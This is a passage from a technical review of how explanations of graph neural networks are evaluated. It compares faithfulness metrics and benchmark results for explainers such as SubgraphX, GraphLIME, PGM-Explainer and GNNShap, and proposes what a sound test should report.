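This provides a set of explanations known to be wrong, which tests of faithfulness rarely have. The table shows the percentage of SMGNN's explanations that each score rejected. A sufficiency score rejects an explanation if the predicted class changes in at least one trial, and a necessity score rejects it if the class stays the same in at least one.

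| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Robust Fid+ | Swapping the rest of the graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12 | 20 | 0 | – | 0 | 48 |
| Digits as graphs | 88 | 58 | 99 | 75 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 59 | 5 | 72 | 65 | 99 | 96 |
| Sentences | 8 | 44 | 4 | – | 14 | 54 |

Robust Fid− fails on the coloured nodes because it deletes only edges, and the network counts nodes. Fid− fails there because keeping only the green node leaves zero red and zero blue nodes, so blue doesn't outnumber red and the extractor returns green again. Fid+ fails on MUTAG because removing the atom that encodes the answer does change the classifier's output.

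Azzolin and colleagues propose the extension sufficiency test (EST), which keeps the explanation, adds back random parts of the graph, and records the largest change in the output. For example, if a graph has three red and two blue nodes and the explanation consists of the green and violet nodes, EST may add back only the two blue ones. This flips the prediction, which shows that the explanation is insufficient.

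Because EST looks for the worst case, it may reject a faithful explanation when one of the reduced graphs was unfamiliar to the model. Azzolin and colleagues accept this to avoid missing bad explanations. EST also can't detect padding. One normally trained network, GSAT, returned entire sentences as explanations, and EST rejected none of them. EST did catch useless explanations that arose without manipulation. On the digits, a normally trained SMGNN highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations, while Fid− rejected 69%.

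LIME and SHAP can't fail in quite this way, because the model is never given their explanations and so can't use them to pass on the answer. The experiments include no post-hoc explainers, so the rejection rates don't transfer to LIME and SHAP. The metrics' blind spots still apply, however, and Robust Fid− will fail to detect a GNN's reliance on node counts whether the explanation comes from an extractor or from GNNShap.

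### Do explanations improve training?

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, published in February 2026, tests explanations by their usefulness in training. An explainer marks the nodes that matter, and a new GNN then trains with a penalty on its sensitivity to all other nodes. If the marked nodes are the true causes of the label, the new GNN should do better on graphs unlike its training data, such as heavier molecules. The score is the relative gain over a GNN trained normally:

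$$\text{EGS}=\frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}}-\text{Perf}_{\text{normal}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{normal}}}\times100\%.$$

A rise in balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77 would give an EGS of 10%. The study trained 11,200 models on four datasets. Guidance from annotated causes usually helped, by up to about 10%. Guidance from the explanations of eight explainers helped less.

Many explainers scored exactly zero on a dataset with planted triangles, but these zeros are weak evidence about the explainers themselves. The procedure reduces each explainer's output to its most common connected pattern of at least three nodes, which was often a plain path. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as relevant and the penalty had no effect. The study also reports only the largest gain among the shifted test sets, which makes positive scores more likely by chance.

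More fundamentally, an explanation gets a high EGS for finding causes in the data. If a GNN relies on a spurious correlation in the dataset, as the newsgroup classifier did with "Posting", a faithful explanation will point to that correlation and should get a poor EGS. This makes the score suitable for a chemist who wants to discover what makes a molecule toxic, but not for an auditor who wants to know why a model rejected the molecule.

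### Criteria that reverse a ranking

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a test without the faults described so far would end the disagreement. The paper isn't specifically about graphs, but two of its criteria, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, correspond to Fid+ and Fid−. A third, infidelity, is the average squared error when attributions are used to predict how much the output will change.

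In their example, a model with four features outputs 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations compete, and the tests of removal and retention use the top two features of each:

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
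| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The first predicts the effect of single removals perfectly, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1. Features 2 and 3 alone produce the highest output, 7, while removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output most. This disagreement doesn't depend on sampling error or poor training, and the four features could equally be edges.

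Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to show about the model. A list of edges may mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The choice between these meanings has to depend on the explanation's intended use.

US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the $k$ factors with the largest Shapley values. In their case study, Shanklin and colleagues show that no other list of $k$ factors gets a higher value on one particular faithfulness score. The score is computed by drawing sets of factors with KernelSHAP's weights, replacing them with an approved applicant's values, and correlating the resulting change in the model's output with the share of the named factors that the set contains. A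 graph benchmark that sampled coalitions in this way would favour Shapley values by construction.

### What a sound test should report

A test of a LIME- or SHAP-style explainer should start from what the explainer's scores mean. For LIME, a study should report the surrogate's error on perturbations that weren't used to fit it. For SHAP, it should report how far the scores are from exact Shapley values on graphs where those can be computed. Neither check shows whether the masking operation suits the user's question, so studies should also report how they remove edges and try different ways of doing it, as Di Mauro and colleagues advise.

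Studies should report both Fid+ and Fid− separately, at several explanation sizes. Random explanations of the same size and the whole receptive field are useful baselines. If a test removes only some edges, the study should also give the removal probabilities and the result for full removal, since a large gap between the partial and full results may come from redundant edges or from inputs unlike the training data. If the test fine-tunes the model, the study should also report how often the fine-tuned and original models agree on intact graphs and on reduced ones.

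Before using a planted motif as an answer key, researchers should check that the GNN responds to it. The dataset with planted triangles suits this check because its negative graphs are positive graphs with one edge removed from every triangle. Removing those edges from a positive graph therefore produces a graph like those the GNN was trained on. If the prediction doesn't change, the triangles can't serve as the answer key for that GNN.

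The test also needs to be checked. A study can run it on inverted rankings and on explanations made of irrelevant nodes, then report how many of these it rejects and how many good explanations it wrongly rejects. The study should report all results with their spread over several trained networks, because a lead of two points means little when the standard deviation is nine.

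## What comparisons between explainers have found

Papers that introduce an explainer usually report that it outperforms others. Comparisons by researchers who are not testing their own method are more informative. Two large comparisons of this kind, from 2022 and 2024, each included only one Shapley-style method, SubgraphX, and one LIME-style method, PGM-Explainer. In both, the ranking of explainers depended on the task, the GNN and the metric.

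### The benchmark that recommended SubgraphX

Yuan and colleagues published an earlier benchmark in a later version of the survey that defined Fid+ and Fid−. They compared seven explainers against random edge scores on six datasets. The table gives some of the results at a sparsity of 0.7. GNN-LRP traces a prediction back through the network along chains of messages.

| Explainer | BBBP Fid+ | BBBP Fid− | BA-2Motifs Fid+ | BA-2Motifs Fid− | BA-Shapes Fid+ | BA-Shapes Fid− |
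|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.45 | −0.02 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| PGExplainer | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

SubgraphX had the best Fid+ on five of the six datasets and the best Fid− on five. Yuan and colleagues recommended it as a baseline "for all cases", but recommended GNNExplainer and PGExplainer only for node classification.

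Three of the survey's four authors, Yuan, Yu and Ji, also wrote the paper that introduced SubgraphX. The test also suits SubgraphX, because both Fid+ and Fid− are close to what its search maximises.

The recommendation is also based only on fidelity. Yuan and colleagues left SubgraphX out of their tests of accuracy and stability because it returns a subgraph instead of a score for each edge. They described GraphLIME, PGM-Explainer and RelEx in the survey but did not test them, so the benchmark provides no evidence about LIME-style methods.

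### GraphXAI

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) presented GraphXAI, a library for testing explainers. Three of the four researchers had earlier derived the bounds on unfaithfulness in *Probing GNN Explainers*. GraphXAI's generator builds artificial graphs by planting many copies of a motif, such as a five-node house, and labels each node by how many copies its neighbourhood touches. The main test graph has 13,150 nodes.

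They kept the top 25% of nodes or edges in each explanation and calculated two scores. Overlap compares the explanation with the planted answer in the same way as the TopoSHAP scores (shared parts divided by all parts in either). Unfaithfulness measures how far the GNN's output moves when it receives only the explanation:

$$1-\exp\big(-\text{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,\hat y')\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the outputs before and after masking. The score is 0 if the output stays the same and approaches 1 as the outputs diverge.

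| Test | Overlap, SubgraphX | Overlap, random | Unfaithfulness, SubgraphX | Unfaithfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graph, nodes, GIN | 0.324 | 0.148 | 0.254 | 0.579 |
| Artificial graph, nodes, GCN | 0.383 | 0.075 | 0.344 | 0.638 |
| Artificial graph, edges | 0.271 | 0.135 | 0.548 | 0.419 |
| Benzene molecules | 0.371 | 0.108 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Fluoride–carbonyl molecules | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.466 | 0.440 |
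| MUTAG molecules | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.611 | 0.590 |

When the explanation consisted of nodes of the artificial graph, SubgraphX had the best overlap and the lowest unfaithfulness of all the methods. When it consisted of edges, SubgraphX still had the best overlap, at twice the random score, but it was less faithful than random edges. PGExplainer had a slightly lower overlap than random edges (0.117) but by far the lowest unfaithfulness (0.171).

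These results are compatible because a GNN may need edges outside the planted answer. Suppose a one-layer GNN averages the features of a target's four neighbours, only one of which belongs to a house. The planted answer has seven edges, six in the house and one linking it to the target. An explanation with only these edges has an overlap of 1, but it removes three of the four messages the GNN averages. Another explanation keeps all four of the target's links and three irrelevant edges further away. It leaves the GNN's output unchanged, but its overlap is only 1/13, or 0.08, because it shares just one edge with the planted answer.

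Node and edge masks also disturb the GNN differently. An edge mask deletes three-quarters of the edges, whereas a node mask probably only blanks features and leaves the edges in place. The random baseline may have had an advantage too. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as drawing from "a node's incident edges". If these are the edges that touch the target node, random explanations keep direct messages to it that a connected subgraph may leave out.

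On molecules, SubgraphX was no more faithful than random, even for benzene, where it found the ring best. Its overlap with the answer key on the fluoride–carbonyl task was near zero, partly because the key can include separate groups of atoms that a small connected subgraph cannot cover together. But such a subgraph could have covered one group, and SubgraphX almost never did. Integrated Gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness on all three molecular datasets, although its overlap with the benzene ring was only 0.044, less than half the random score.

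PGM-Explainer did little better than random on the artificial graph. Its unfaithfulness was 0.541 with a GIN and 0.622 with a GCN, compared with 0.579 and 0.638 for random nodes. Agarwal and colleagues also tested explanations made of node features, but all methods, including random selection, had an unfaithfulness between 0.015 and 0.017. Such a test can't distinguish good feature explanations from bad ones, so it provides little evidence of how a method like GraphLIME, which they didn't include, would have done.

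### How the GNN changes the ranking

The two earlier benchmarks used only one or two GNN architectures. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) tested 12 explainers on eight architectures and six artificial datasets. They excluded networks with a training accuracy below about 95%. They measured plausibility as the area under the ROC curve for finding the planted motif, so 0.5 is chance level. The table shows some results for recognising graphs that contain a 3×3 grid. RG-Explainer uses reinforcement learning to build explanations step by step.

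| Explainer | GCN | GIN | Set2Set | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-Explainer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SubgraphX | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The GCN and Set2Set networks have the same message-passing layers but different readouts. The GCN averages the node representations, while Set2Set combines them with a recurrent network. Among all 12 explainers, RG-Explainer came first on the GCN and last on Set2Set, while SubgraphX came seventh on the GCN and first on Set2Set. A benchmark that used only the GCN would therefore have led to a very different recommendation. The readout may not be the only cause of these differences, because separately trained networks can learn different patterns.

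In graph classification, SubgraphX had the best average plausibility and fidelity across architectures. This result, from researchers who had no part in SubgraphX, supports Yuan and colleagues' recommendation of it for that task. In node classification, GNNExplainer did best on average. On BA-Shapes, its plausibility ranged from 0.61 to 1.00, while SubgraphX's was between 0.48 and 0.51 for every architecture and every node role in the house motif.

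In Longa and colleagues' comparison, PGM-Explainer scored between 0.48 and 0.50 on BA-Shapes and all four graph-classification datasets, whatever the architecture. These scores are hard to reconcile with Vu and Thai's report that it found 95% of the relevant nodes on one of their datasets. Such uniform scores suggest that its output contained almost no information about the motifs, but the cause could be the way Longa and colleagues ran it.

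They also found that networks often learn to recognise only one of two classes and predict the other by default. In one task, each graph contained a house whose nodes were all blue or all green. PGExplainer's fidelity for the Set2Set network was 0.01 on blue houses and 0.90 on green ones. If a network predicts "blue" because it detects no green house, there may be no subgraph that explains the prediction. Such failures don't show up in the rankings, which use only the best-explained class for each combination of dataset, network and explainer.

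The planted answers were also imperfect. A network can recognise the 3×3 grid from a single square, since the rest of the graph contains no squares. In another task, the networks classified graphs by whether they contained one, two, or at least three star-shaped patterns. When Longa and colleagues gave the networks only the stars, every network predicted at least three, even when there was only one. An explainer that found exactly the planted stars would therefore have high plausibility but poor fidelity.

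### GraphLIME as a subgraph explainer

A more recent comparison, from July 2026, includes GraphLIME. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* introduces SeeExplainer, which divides a graph into clusters around well-connected nodes and keeps the clusters and linking edges whose removal lowers the output most. The study tested it against six other methods on ten graph-classification datasets. The score is Fid+ minus Fid−, in percentage points, averaged over sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.9. The results on six of the datasets were:

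| Explainer and network | MUTAG | Mutagenicity | IMDB-BINARY | PROTEINS | DHFR | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME, GIN | 41.3 | 11.9 | −4.1 | 30.4 | −1.7 | 47.3 |
| GraphLIME, GCN | 38.9 | 2.6 | −10.8 | 25.4 | −9.3 | 33.7 |
| GNNExplainer, GIN | 1.1 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 2.8 | 29.5 |
| GNNExplainer, GCN | 2.0 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 20.1 |
| SeeExplainer, GIN | 64.2 | 78.6 | 53.6 | 58.4 | 76.2 | 95.7 |
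| SeeExplainer, GCN | 63.3 | 87.7 | 48.3 | 62.7 | 55.3 | 96.1 |

GraphLIME came second in four of the 20 combinations of dataset and network, but its score was negative in eight. Results differed greatly even between MUTAG and Mutagenicity, two datasets with the same task.

The main difficulty is that GraphLIME in its original form cannot produce these explanations. It scores only features and needs a prediction for every node, whereas a graph classifier makes one prediction for the whole graph. The study wrongly describes GraphLIME as perturbing nodes to find the important ones, and gives no procedure for converting GraphLIME's output into subgraphs.

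One could rank nodes by how many of the selected features they have, or fit HSIC Lasso to perturbed copies of the graph, as StGraphLIME does. These are different explainers, and the choice between them could change the scores completely. IMDB-BINARY's graphs of actors have no node features, so one would have to invent features before scoring them. The figures are therefore for an unspecified adaptation of GraphLIME.

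SeeExplainer's large lead is also doubtful. Its score changes by only about one part in a billion between sparsity levels, which the study attributes to the lack of a parameter that controls the explanation's size. The other methods had to produce explanations of a set size, while SeeExplainer apparently returned the same subgraph every time. If that subgraph was larger than the others, its size could explain part of the lead.

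### Stability under small changes to the graph

One might expect an explanation to stay similar when a small change to the graph leaves the prediction intact. In GraphXAI's test of node explanations for a GIN, instability was 0.98 for PGM-Explainer, 0.75 for SubgraphX and 0.22 for PGExplainer, compared with 0.92 for random scores. With edge explanations, SubgraphX was more stable than PGExplainer (instability of 0.82 against 1.00).

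Stability alone does not show that an explainer is good, because one that always returned the same answer would be perfectly stable. In Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, DeepLIFT, which comes from image models, was the most stable explainer but the least accurate at finding planted motifs.

In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025) searched for a few edges to add or remove that would most alter PGExplainer's explanation without changing the predicted class. On one artificial graph of about 300 nodes, changing fewer than six edges on average reduced the overlap between PGExplainer's explanations and the planted answer from 0.64 to 0.38. Changing 15 random edges had almost no effect, but these were spread over the whole graph and would often have missed the target's neighbourhood.

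The same changes also affected explainers that the search had not targeted. On that graph, GNNExplainer's overlap fell from 0.71 to 0.40 and SubgraphX's from 0.53 to 0.38. But the overlap of randomly chosen edges also fell, from 0.17 to 0.10. That is a relative loss of 44%, the same as GNNExplainer's and more than SubgraphX's 30%. Part of the decline therefore probably comes from the altered graph, where new edges can make the planted motif a smaller share of the neighbourhood. SubgraphX lost a larger share of its overlap than random selection did on three of the six graphs in this test.

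A changed explanation can also be faithful. On the 300-node graph, the predicted class rarely changed, but its probability moved by 0.14 on average, so the GNN was probably using different information. Li and colleagues conclude that users cannot trust these explanations. Their results show that an explanation can change considerably while the predicted class stays the same, but they don't show how much of that change comes from the explainer rather than the GNN.

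### Recent comparisons with Shapley-based methods

Newer papers still use SubgraphX as a baseline. *QGShap* compared its exact Shapley values with SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on two small artificial datasets. On one dataset, QGShap and SubgraphX both found the two most important nodes every time. On the other, QGShap scored 1.00 and SubgraphX scored 0.79. The graphs had at most eight nodes each, so these results are weak evidence about larger graphs.

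*SliceGX* (2025), which explains individual layers of a GNN, includes the Shapley-based methods SubgraphX, SAME and FlowX among its baselines. SAME searches for explanations made of several separate pieces, and FlowX scores the routes that messages take through the layers. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), which computes a version of Shapley values for continuous inputs, also uses FlowX as a baseline. The paper compares methods at equal sparsity and warns that removing parts of a graph may distort fidelity scores.

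Such comparisons often require converting edge scores into node scores, and the conversion rule can affect the ranking. Suppose a hub has ten edges, one with a score of 1 and nine with 0, and the edge that scores 1 leads to a node with no other edges. Longa and colleagues average the scores of a node's edges, which gives the hub 0.1 and the other node 1. The 2026 paper instead selects both ends of the highest-scoring edges, so the hub counts as important too. Averaging therefore puts edge-based explainers such as GNNShap at a disadvantage when the important nodes are hubs with many irrelevant edges.

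For GraphSVX, GNNShap and GStarX, much of the evidence still comes from the papers that introduced them or a competitor.

### Summary of the explainers

For every graph explainer in the table except SubgraphX, the favourable evidence comes from the researchers who introduced it. Running times from different studies are not directly comparable because the studies used different hardware and graphs.

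| Explainer | What it scores | What it masks | Cost | Best evidence for | Best evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP for tables | The target's own features | Feature values | One model run per sample | Suitable if the question concerns only the target's features | Leave out the links and the neighbours' separate contributions |
| GraphLIME | Features in a neighbourhood | Nothing | One pass of the GNN and a convex fit | Selected fewer noise features than LIME | Can credit features the GNN ignores |
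| Edge-level LIME | Edges | Part or all of a message | 1 second per explanation on Cora | Found 99% of benzene-ring bonds | Found fewer relevant edges than GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes |
| PGM-Explainer | Nodes | Features, set to their mean | 734 seconds for 100 Cora nodes | Found 95% of relevant nodes on one artificial dataset | At chance level on planted motifs in five datasets |
| StGraphLIME | Nodes, edges or groups | Nodes, or features by adding noise | About 200 model runs per graph | Found two separate hubs in 75–83% of graphs | The samples needed grow rapidly with the size of the important set |
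| GraphSVX | The target's features and other nodes | Features, set to their average; nodes, by isolating them | 908 seconds for 100 Cora nodes | Found planted motifs better than three rivals on nearly all tasks | Its shortcut changes the Shapley values |
| GNNShap | Edges | Edges, by deletion | 7 seconds for 100 Cora nodes | Removing 80% of Cora's edges cost under 2% accuracy | No comparison with random pruning |
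| SubgraphX | Connected subgraphs | Node features, set to zero | 78 seconds per BBBP molecule | Best average rank across architectures in graph classification | Less faithful than random edges on GraphXAI's artificial graph |
| GStarX | Nodes | Everything outside small sampled subgraphs | 31 seconds per BBBP molecule | Best combined fidelity on four of six datasets | Found the BA-2Motifs pattern much less well than SubgraphX |
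| MAGE | Pairs of nodes and connected motifs | Nodes, with outputs for disconnected coalitions replaced by sums | Sampled runs on connected subgraphs | Found motifs better than with ordinary Shapley interactions | Can credit nodes the GNN ignores |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | Nodes and groups of nodes | Features, set to the graph's mean | 7,693 model calls for a 30-atom molecule | Exact values for its value function | Needs a linear readout and small receptive fields |
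| TN-SHAP-G | Nodes and groups of nodes | Features or nodes | About 50 model calls and a slow fit | Similarity of 0.99 to exact node values on small graphs | Exact only for the surrogate |
| TopoSHAP | Atoms, bonds and rings | Features, links and the part's place in the readout | 3–4 seconds per molecule | Matched annotated motifs better than SubgraphX on four datasets | A ring can carry information about absent atoms |
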